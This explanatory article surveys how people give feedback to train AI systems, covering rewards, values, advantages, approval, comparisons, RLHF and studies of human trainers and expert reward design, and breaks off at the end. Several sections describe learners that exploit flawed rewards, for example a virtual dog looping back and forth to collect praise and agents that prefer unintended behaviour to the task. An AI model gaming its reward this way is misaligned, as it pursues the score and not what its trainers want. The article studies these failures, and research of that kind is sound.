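# What feedback can people give an AI reliably? Rewards, expected utility, approval and bounds

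## What can a person be asked to judge about an AI's behaviour?

Human feedback is information that people give about an AI system's behaviour so that developers can train the system on it. The person giving the feedback is called the evaluator, or sometimes the overseer, supervisor, trainer or annotator. An evaluator might score a chatbot's answer, pick the better of two robot movements, or approve a step that a software agent proposes. Developers use human feedback because they cannot write many goals as a formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what formula would suit a household robot or a car on busy city streets.

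Any method that trains on feedback has to assume what the evaluator's answer measures. Two common assumptions are that it measures how good a single event was, or how good the whole course of events will be. The same action can be good by one measure and bad by the other, and there is evidence that people mix the two up.

### A choice with consequences

Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in a state s, which describes its situation, and takes an action a. It then gets a number, the reward R(s, a), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability π(a | s) that it takes action a in state s.

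Suppose an AI assistant has drafted a blunt email to one of its user's clients. It can send the email now or ask the user first. Sending it now brings a reward of +1 for finishing the job, but there is a 30% chance that the client takes offence and leaves, which is worth −10. Asking brings −0.5 for interrupting the user, then +1 when the email goes out safely. Kinds of feedback differ largely in who has to know the rewards, which depend on what the user cares about, and who has to know the probability, which depends on the client.

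A reward is how good one step or event is in itself, leaving out what it leads to. On immediate reward, sending wins by +1 to −0.5. The return is the sum of the rewards over a course of events:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks later rewards. With no discounting (γ = 1), sending has a return of +1 if the client stays and −9 if the client leaves. Asking always has a return of 0.5.

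The value V of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there onward, given its policy. The action value Q is the return that it can expect if it first takes a particular action and then follows its policy:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

Here E stands for an average that gives each possibility a weight equal to its probability. For the email:

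Q(send) = 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2

Q(ask) = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5

If the assistant does each half the time, the value of its situation is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.75. ("Value" here has nothing to do with moral values. Lambert complains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also known as the RLHF Book, that papers in the field use the word in both senses without specifying which.) The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state, counting later effects. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* gives the formula as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

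| | Send now | Ask first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate reward | +1 | −0.5 |
| Action value Q | −2 | +0.5 |
| Advantage, if the assistant asks half the time | −1.25 | +1.25 |
| Advantage, if it asks nine times in ten | −2.25 | +0.25 |

Asking scores higher in every row that includes later effects. But the advantages change as the assistant improves, and once it always asks, the advantage of asking is zero. The reward and Q for asking do not change. An evaluator who reports advantages will therefore praise the same good action less and less.

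Discounting can reverse the assistant's preference for asking. If the later events come one step after the choice, Q(send) is 1 − 3γ and Q(ask) is −0.5 + γ, so the assistant does better to send when γ is below 0.375. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Barto notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent which maximises immediate reward can lose access to later rewards and end up with a lower return.

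Economists and decision theorists usually start from whole outcomes instead of steps. A utility function U gives each complete outcome o a number, and the expected utility of a choice is the average of those numbers over its possible outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

If the utility of an outcome is its return, expected utility equals Q. For sending, both are 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−9) = −2. But utility may not be a sum of rewards for each step. A user may not mind one interruption a day but be furious at the fifth, and a fixed reward of −0.5 per interruption can't capture that unless the state records how many there have been.

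The usual justification for such numbers is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions chooses as though maximising the expected value of some utility function. Real preferences don't always meet those conditions. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular in complex cases, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. The theorem also doesn't fix the scale. Doubling every utility, or adding 3 to each, changes no choice, so "how much is this worth?" has an answer only after someone has chosen a zero and a unit.

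### What each question demands of the evaluator

With reward-type feedback, the evaluator gives a number to each step or event and the AI maximises the sum. The user in the example would enter −0.5 for an interruption, +1 when an email goes out and −10 if a client leaves. The user needs no foresight and only has to notice each event and say how good it was. The AI finds out, by trial or from a model of the world, that blunt emails lose this client 30% of the time. This division of labour looks attractive because the person does the easier part. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to their textbook on reinforcement learning (the field that studies learning from rewards), say that values are much harder to determine than rewards, and that most of the algorithms they cover centre on estimating values. In a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they add that rewards should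 convey what the designer wants and not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one that is also rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

But the evaluator must leave predicted consequences out of each score. Suppose the risk of losing the client were 4% instead of 30%. Sending would then be worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, slightly more than asking, which is worth 0.5. If the user scores each action by its long-run worth and also scores the later events, the AI counts those events twice. Its totals are then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for sending and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for asking, so it asks when it should have sent.

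Designers have interpreted such numbers in different ways. Kaufmann and colleagues describe TAMER, a method that treats a person's feedback as an estimate of Q under the best possible policy, and the later COACH, which treats it as an advantage. They add that few people give rewards directly, partly because it takes a lot of effort, the AI has to wait for each number, and people find it hard to keep the numbers consistent.

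In full-utility feedback, a person judges either how good a whole course of events is or the expected utility of a choice, and the second is much more demanding. For finished courses of events, the user would give +1 to the blunt email that went well, −9 to the one that lost the client and 0.5 to asking. The user has to weigh everything that happened, but the AI handles the probabilities. For choices, the user would have to give −2 to sending the blunt email and 0.5 to asking. To work out those numbers, the user needs the rewards and the 30% chance of losing the client. In longer tasks, the user must also predict what the assistant will do next, because the value of a choice depends on the policy that follows it. The AI then only has to pick the choice with the larger number.

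Approval feedback also requires the evaluator to predict an action's consequences, but less precisely. The evaluator rates an action at the time the AI takes it, all things considered, and the AI trains on that rating alone. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, define it by a single condition, that whichever of two actions the evaluator prefers in a given state gets the higher rating. So 3 out of 10 for sending and 8 out of 10 for asking meet the definition just as well as −2 and 0.5. The user also doesn't need to estimate the risk of losing the client at exactly 30%. Asking is better whenever that risk, p, exceeds 5%, because 1 − 10p is then below 0.5, so a rough sense that this client is touchy is enough.

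The AI predicts the rating. A developer can take an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, use approval as the reward, and set γ to 0. With γ = 0, an assistant trained on rewards sends the email, while one trained on approval asks. The drawback is that the AI adds no foresight of its own. Uesato and colleagues assume for their proofs that the user knows the environment well enough to approve of the right actions, and the case for approval depends on how often that is true.

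In a comparison, the evaluator says which of two responses or pieces of behaviour is better, without giving either a number. The evaluator needs the same foresight as for approval if neither action has happened yet, but can compare two recordings just by watching them and judging which is better. Each answer carries little information, and the AI or the people who train it must then build a numerical scale from the answers.

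A bound query is a yes-or-no question about whether an outcome or plan is worth at least a stated amount. The answer uses the same scale as an exact value, but only limits where the value lies. For example, if a person says that asking first is worth at least 0 and sending now is not, then asking first is the better choice. With a threshold of −3, the answer would be yes for both options, so it would give the AI no reason to prefer either.

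The evaluator can also put bounds on the values of outcomes alone and leave the forecasting to the AI. Suppose the user answers that losing the client is worth less than −5. Given the 30% chance of that loss and the smaller rewards, the AI can work out that sending is worth less than 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5. Asking is therefore the better choice, even though nobody stated the −10. This method requires more of the AI, which has to keep track of the utility set, meaning every utility function that still fits the answers, and needs a rule for choosing when those functions rank the options differently.

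### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human judgements. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. The RLHF Book describes three steps for language models. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect judgements about which responses to a prompt are better, and fit a reward model to those judgements. This second network, usually also a language model, gives each response a single score. Finally, the first model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this procedure in 2022. In robotics and games, the evaluator typically compares short stretches of behaviour, and the developers alternate between fitting the reward model and training the agent.

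To get from "better" to a score, the fitting step needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If options i and j have scores rᵢ and rⱼ, the probability that the evaluator prefers i is

P(i ≻ j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ))

If two options have equal scores, the evaluator has a 50% chance of picking either. With a gap of 2.5, which is the gap in Q between asking and sending, the chance of picking the higher-scoring option is 92%. So under this model, evaluators make mistakes more often when the options are close. The Boltzmann choice rule extends this to any number of options: P(i) = exp(βrᵢ) / Σ exp(βrⱼ), where the sum runs over all the options and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the best one. At β = 0 the pick is random, and at a very large β the evaluator almost always picks the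 best option. With two options and β = 1, the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the evaluators' actual answers as probable as possible. In practice, training minimises the average of −log P(chosen ≻ rejected) over the data. A pair contributes 0.69 if the reward model scores both options equally, 0.08 if it ranks them correctly by a margin of 2.5, and 2.58 if it ranks them wrongly by the same margin, so wrongly ranked pairs influence the adjustment most.

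The formula uses only the difference between scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of −2 and 0.5, for example, give the same probabilities as 98 and 100.5. The AI therefore can't learn from comparisons whether the better of two options is any good, but it can learn this from a bound query.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons in one stage, and methods that take feedback from other AI systems. It also covers verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths problem, for example. No such check exists for tact in an email, so developers still need somebody's judgement there.

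The difference between judging a step and judging where it leads comes up again in training models to reason. Process reward models score each step of a written solution, and Lambert notes that the labels record whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. Outcome reward models learn from the final answer and estimate, at every point in the text, the probability that the solution will end up correct. That estimate is close to a value in the sense above, while the step label is closer to a reward.

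Ordinary RLHF calls the score a reward whatever the evaluator had in mind, but what they had in mind can change which action the assistant learns to take. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an evaluator choosing between "send now" and "ask first" prefers asking 18% of the time if they judge by immediate reward, and 92% of the time if they judge by expected return. An evaluator who judges by how each case turned out prefers sending in 62% of the comparisons where the client stayed and in almost none where the client left, so they prefer asking 56% of the time overall. All three want the same things for the user, but a developer who fitted a separate reward model to each evaluator's choices between the two actions would end up with two assistants that ask and one that sends the email.

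## What do people mean by the rewards they hand out?

Researchers have asked people to train a simulated robot, dog or child. Each person watches the learner act and responds at once, usually with a slider or buttons that run from punishment to reward. In these experiments, the responses often don't behave like rewards in the technical sense. People often score the same event differently depending on how well the learner has been doing, and a learner that maximises the sum of its scores often fails to learn the task.

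### Rewards for things that haven't happened yet

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. People could send any number from −1 to 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the number was about it. The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q by trial and error, and treated each number as a reward. The algorithm ignored the clicks, which were there to show the experimenters what people had in mind.

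The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. There was no achievement to reward, so the experimenters concluded that people were telling Sophie what to pick up next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had just used. Q-learning credits a reward to whatever the robot has just done, so it can't use the reward as a hint about what to do next.

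On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the robot, Sophie, was still doing badly. They may have wanted to encourage it, or they may have given up on negative rewards because they saw no effect. Too much praise is risky with an algorithm that adds up its rewards, because the robot can then collect more reward by carrying on than by finishing the task.

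People did learn from watching the robot. Many stopped sending object rewards once they noticed these made no difference, and all but one person taught Sophie the task. In a second paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot so it could take guidance as well as feedback, and its learning improved significantly on several measures.

### TAMER and the evaluator's foresight

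*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) trains an agent to predict the score that an evaluator would give to each action in each state. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted score and adds nothing for later scores, because the method assumes that the evaluator has already taken the future into account. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are scoring, so an agent that acts quickly spreads each score over its recent actions.

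TAMER uses scores much as approval training does, but its evaluators may not know that they should look ahead. If they score only the immediate event, the assistant in the email example sends the email.

The method can work very well. Knox and Stone's agent learned to clear more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a person. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version with a deep neural network that came to play better than its trainers. People can evidently judge some actions that they couldn't perform as well.

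### Incentives or messages?

Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for taking a step towards the house. The owner might mean the biscuit as an incentive, which works if the dog wants as many biscuits as possible. Or the owner might mean it as a message that the step was right. For a single action, such as pressing a lever once, both meanings lead to the same behaviour, but the behaviour can differ over several steps.

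When the dog reaches the door, going in earns +1 and ends the lesson. Walking back one tile earns −0.5, and walking forward to the door again earns +1, because it is a good step. The dog gains 0.5 each time it goes back and forth. If it maximises the sum of its rewards, it will do this forever and never go in. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. A dog that takes the scores as messages learns that forward is right and back is wrong, and goes into the house.

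Discounting doesn't necessarily help. Let L be the value of looping for ever, starting at the door:

L = −0.5 + γ + γ²L, so L = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.9, L is about 2.1, more than the 1 the dog gets for going in. The dog prefers to finish only when γ is below about 0.82. A TAMER agent doesn't have this problem, because it only compares −0.5 for going back with +1 for going in. The evaluator could also remove the cycle by penalizing the step back by at least 1, or by giving no reward for the step forward.

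Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* to test whether people create these cycles. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalysed both in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, and added more experiments. Participants taught a virtual dog to cross a three-by-three grid to a house, going up two tiles and right two, without stepping on the four garden tiles. They gave feedback with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

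In the first experiment, 39 people each scored 24 single steps by 24 different dogs. The researchers then added up the scores along possible routes. One six-step loop, most of the way along the path and back through the garden, earned an average total of +1.20. A scolding might hurt a dog more than praise pleases it, whatever the numbers on the slider, so the researchers also asked people what the dogs would prefer. Of the 39, 35 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. Based on their own answers to such questions, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop worth repeating.

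The participants didn't all use rewards in the same way, however. One group of 15 mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. Only five of those 16 left out the house when asked to describe the goal, so most had understood the task. A learner that took every reward to mean "this was the correct step" would misinterpret this group's rewards too.

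The researchers also checked whether the labels on the slider mattered. They gave 40 people a purely physical scale, from a shock to treats, and another 40 a purely verbal one, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Almost the same number of people created cycles in each group, 36 with the physical scale and 35 with the verbal one.

To test whether people start with generous rewards and withdraw them once the dog has learned, the researchers showed 37 people a dog that improved over several days, whatever feedback it got. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop, and people still gave it +0.67 in total. In a version with 41 people and seven perfect days, the total fell to about +0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the correct steps on the way to the house still earned clearly positive scores of about 0.4. People's ratings of the dog's ability closely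 followed its real ability, so they knew it had learned the task.

The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used learners that actually responded to the feedback. Some of these algorithms maximised the sum of their scores, and the others treated the scores as messages and inferred from them which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught both types to stay on the path, but they could teach the whole task only to the second type. The maximisers kept collecting rewards along the path, and people didn't lower those rewards in response. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom instead of a dog. A simulated teacher that rewarded reaching the house, and punished garden steps and walking backwards, successfully taught all of the algorithms, so the failures weren't due to the algorithms.

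This is strong evidence that people don't naturally design incentives for a reward maximiser, at least in small virtual worlds. It's less clear what they do instead. Ho and colleagues say their experiments rule out pure reinforcement but don't predict people's scores in detail, and that people may mix the two strategies in other settings.

Treating rewards as messages also makes sense for the learner. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that feedback from other people works best as information about the value of an action. They give the example of a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. A student who only wanted praise would have no reason to keep writing that way after the mentor stopped reading, but one who took the praise as information about good writing would still find the lesson useful.

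Some algorithms take this approach. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out one called Advise, in which people label actions "right" or "wrong" and give the correct label with probability C. If an action has Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, Advise estimates the probability that it is right as

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If Advise assumes that each label has a 0.8 chance of being correct (C = 0.8), three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give an estimated 94% chance that the action is right. The labels change the policy directly and aren't added to a sum of future rewards, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a loop of praised actions. But if someone praises an action early in training and criticises it later, the two labels cancel out. Advise treats the disagreement as a mistake, although the evaluator may have meant both.

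### The same step can earn praise or punishment

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them.

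People scored every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved as its label suggested. In the third round, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the scores for the first step of that round, which was the same in all three conditions.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
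| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad, and to punish it otherwise. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, but those trainers might have been tired. Tiredness doesn't explain why the typical score changes from positive to negative.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that advantage is a good model of feedback. It does predict that people will praise a dog for taking the detour if it used to walk through the green tiles. But it doesn't fit the scores for the alright dog, which always took the detour. The advantage of taking it again was zero, yet people gave that dog −18.3 on average. That is lower than the score for the good dog, which had got worse, though the difference wasn't significant. The experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on earlier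 behaviour than that it equals advantage. People may have expected the alright dog to improve by the third round, and punished it for not doing so.

A 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, accepts that this kind of feedback is better represented as advantage than as reward, but doesn't treat this as established for other signals. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) plots real-time scores from 50 evaluators in bowling, treasure-hunting and hide-and-seek games, and finds that nearly identical stretches of behaviour got very different scores at different moments. Changing expectations could explain some of that variation, but so could delayed reactions or lapses of attention. An algorithm that treated all of it as information about advantage would probably learn from noise.

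### COACH: learning from advantages

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback that changes as the learner improves. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. The critic's estimate is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. With accurate values, this equals the advantage on average. COACH replaces the critic with a person:

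1. In state s, the agent picks an action a according to its policy π.
2. The evaluator gives a score f.
3. The agent changes the parameters θ of its policy by Δθ = α f ∇log π(a | s).

Here α is the learning rate, and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. A positive score therefore makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero changes nothing.

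When the assistant asks before sending half of its emails, the advantage of asking is +1.25. If a single parameter controls how often it asks, then with α = 1 and the standard logistic formula, one score of +1.25 for asking raises the probability of asking from 50% to 65%. A score of −1.25 for sending has the same effect. Once the assistant asks nine times in ten, the advantage of asking is only +0.25, and a score of that size raises the probability by about 0.2 percentage points. The evaluator can stop praising the assistant for asking without causing it to unlearn the behavior.

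Policy-gradient methods provide the mathematical reason for using advantages. They adjust a policy in the direction that most increases its expected return, which is the average of Q(s, a) × ∇log π(a | s) over the situations and actions that the agent encounters. Replacing Q(s, a) with the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), doesn't change this average, because it subtracts the same amount from the score of every action in a state. The algorithm can therefore use advantages reported by an evaluator. To report them exactly, the evaluator would have to know the agent's policy, which in practice people estimate by watching the agent.

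Advantages also match some useful training habits, such as giving more praise for bigger improvements. Suppose three actions have Q values of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5, and the trainer praises it. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5, and the trainer criticises it. These responses would conflict if feedback were a fixed label for each action, but COACH treats feedback as an advantage, so they help the agent to improve in stages.

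The researchers tried a real-time version of COACH on a small wheeled robot that used a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It allows for the trainer's reaction time and applies each score to earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and deliberately used the habits that COACH is designed for, so the trial doesn't show how well COACH works with ordinary users.

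In one test, TAMER unlearned a behaviour because of praise. The trainer first gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single small reward. The robot then moved forward, because TAMER used the small reward as a new, lower estimate of how good staying still was. COACH would have made staying still more likely after the same reward.

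### What E-COACH proves

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, point out that the original COACH ignores discounting. In their example, going left brings 4 now and 10 one step later, while going right brings 10 now. Left is better only if 4 + 10γ > 10, which requires a discount factor γ above 0.6. COACH behaves as though γ were 1, so it can choose left even when right is better.

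E-COACH, a variant of COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ and applies each score to every action so far in the episode, without reducing the weight of older actions. It provably converges for three kinds of feedback, assuming that the evaluator gives one of them consistently.

If people give rewards, each action gets credit for its return, the sum of its own reward and all later ones. E-COACH then moves, on average, in the same direction as a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and it converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (a point with zero slope that isn't an optimum).

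When the scores are advantages, also crediting an action with later scores does not double-count its later effects on average, even though an advantage already includes them. Advantages measure actions against the agent's usual behaviour, so the advantages of its own future actions average zero and only add noise to the credit.

The third kind is policy feedback, where the evaluator gives 1 if the action matches the behaviour they want and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that always matches earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each mistake removes a term, so the behaviour the evaluator wants earns the highest total. Shah and colleagues show that an agent close to the best policy for these scores is also close to the best policy for the original task.

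The sum in that argument goes on for ever, which matters in a task like the dog's. At γ = 0.9, going into the house is worth 10 if correct behaviour continues to earn 1 at every step, and looping at the door is worth about 4.7. But if the scores stop once the dog is inside, going in is worth only 1, so looping is worth more. E-COACH can use several kinds of feedback because it maximises a sum, but that also leaves it open to positive cycles. It worked well with all three kinds of feedback in simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, but the simulated scores followed the definitions exactly, which real people's scores might not.

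### Would training the evaluators solve the problem?

Perhaps people give unsuitable rewards only because nobody has told them how the algorithm works, and some evidence supports this. Zhang and colleagues note that instructions can change the kind of feedback trainers give, which also varies between tasks and people. Sophie's trainers changed their approach as they came to understand the robot. The simulated teacher in the dog experiments shows that workable incentives existed, and a person could learn its rule in a minute.

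But ordinary instructions and motivation weren't enough. Sophie's trainers used rewards as guidance even though they had been told that rewards were feedback. They also had more experience of machine learning than one would expect of the public, rating themselves 3.7 out of 7 on average. In the dog experiments, people had to pass comprehension questions before the first task, and in the later experiments the researchers promised a bonus that depended on how well the learner did alone. People still didn't adapt, even when they could watch the learner circling. Ho and colleagues add that positive cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning.

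None of this directly tests a course that explains how a maximiser adds up its scores and gives people practice at finding loops. Such a course might well work on nine tiles. In a kitchen with 10,000 states, an evaluator who rewards individual steps can't check every loop. Rewarding only the finished cake would avoid most loops, but the robot would get no feedback until it happened to bake one. Someone rewarding steps would also have to keep scoring the same step the same way as the robot improved, which people in the "bad", "alright" and "good" experiment didn't do.

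Training people to suit the algorithm is still reasonable, and researchers have also tried it with comparisons, teaching people to judge the way a preference model assumes they do. But for scores given during live training, the evidence so far favours adapting the algorithm. In the dog experiments, people with no special training could teach the whole task once the learner stopped treating their praise as something to collect.

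## Can people write down a reward function that says what they want?

When people score a learner during live training, their scores for the same event shift with how well it has been doing. A reward function written in advance gives the same event the same number every time, and its designer can think about each number for as long as necessary. But published reward functions often favour behaviour that their designers can't have wanted, and experts make serious mistakes when writing them even for tiny tasks.

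### When crashing scores more than staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail. They proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions. Four detect definite faults: rewards for a style of driving instead of its results, a ranking of outcomes that people would reject, the wrong tolerance for risk, and loopholes that an agent can learn to exploit. The other four look for warning signs, such as outcomes left out of the reward function or numbers tuned by trial and error.

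In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward function rewarded a style of driving. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

To check whether the reward functions ranked outcomes correctly, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and in seven the car that crashed scored higher. One of the seven came from a racing game. The other six included a penalty that a crash would trigger, but it was too small. In a system called CIRL, hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian subtracted 100 points. The car also gained one point per km/h of speed, ten times a second, so at 60 km/h it gained 100 points in 0.17 seconds.

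A car trained this way would still score highest by completing the drive, because a crash ends the drive and loses the points for the rest of the journey. The small penalty therefore doesn't give the car a reason to crash on purpose, but it matters when the car has to weigh a risk of crashing against not driving at all.

Knox and colleagues measured this with an indifference test. Take three outcomes: a successful drive, staying put and a crash. At some probability p of success, a gamble between success and a crash is worth exactly as much as staying put. One of the two functions that passed the previous check, which Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing road junctions, gives −0.01 every 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that time runs out after 20:

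Success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8

Staying put: −100 × 0.01 = −1

Crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

Indifference: −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p = 9.1 / 10.9 ≈ 0.835

The car therefore scores better by driving than by staying parked as long as fewer than 16.5% of its attempts, or about one in six, end in a crash. With a crossing of about 20 metres, that rate means one collision every 0.11 km. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score better than a parked car.

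The same arithmetic gives the crash rates for larger penalties:

| Penalty for a collision | Crash rate at which driving and staying put are equal | Distance per collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 16.5% | 0.11 km |
| 100 | 1.8% | 1.1 km |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 11 km |
| 180,000 | 0.001% | 2,000 km |

The last row is roughly the drunk teenager's rate. All four penalties rank the outcomes in the same order, which anyone could have provided, but they imply very different attitudes to risk.

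The crash rate also depends on details that seem unrelated to safety. At junctions with a blocked view, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20. A car that stays put then loses 3 points instead of 1, and if a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even crash rate rises to 35%. Presumably nobody intended the car to accept twice the risk when its view is blocked.

Small penalties are practical because a car that drives badly and loses a huge number of points for each crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training, but somebody still has to choose the true value. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their numbers by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily, so the penalties probably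 reflect what helped training more than how bad the designers thought a crash was.

### What thirty experts wrote

The driving researchers may not have been trying to state their goals exactly. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave people a goal and watched them try to write a reward function for it. The 30 participants were 17 PhD students, five master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and a postdoctoral researcher, all of whom had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had an hour, and the ten whose agents performed best would get a $10 bonus.

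The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at every step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

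A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with every available algorithm. But 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Of the functions, 83% worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% also worked when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that people rated how good each state was and forgot that the agent would add up the ratings. Of the participants, 83% described rating states this way, while only 30% mentioned the sum. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. This is a fairly sensible ranking of states, but the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink for ever. When the food is nine steps away, the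 agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty again, and every hungry, thirsty step on the way back earns −1. Staying at the water earns 0.3 for most steps. Another participant described this problem aloud, yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty.

Participants also overfitted their reward functions, tailoring them too closely to one algorithm or its settings. Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, and retested all their functions with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), at least one algorithm did clearly better with a function the participant had discarded than with the one they submitted. One person's discarded function kept the agent fed for a total of about 138,000 steps during training, compared with about 1,000 for the submitted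 one.

Booth and colleagues found the same problem in a larger computer experiment with 5,196 reward functions. They ranked the functions by how well agents learned from them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. A reward function that works well in testing may therefore describe the goal poorly.

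Many participants made a mistake similar to that of the people training virtual dogs, even though the participants already knew how a reward maximiser works and most of the dog trainers did not. This was one game, though, and an engineer given a week would probably notice an agent that never stopped drinking.

### How a small reward for a means can take over

Water was only a means to eating, and even a small reward for reaching a means can do damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example, which Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), explain in detail.

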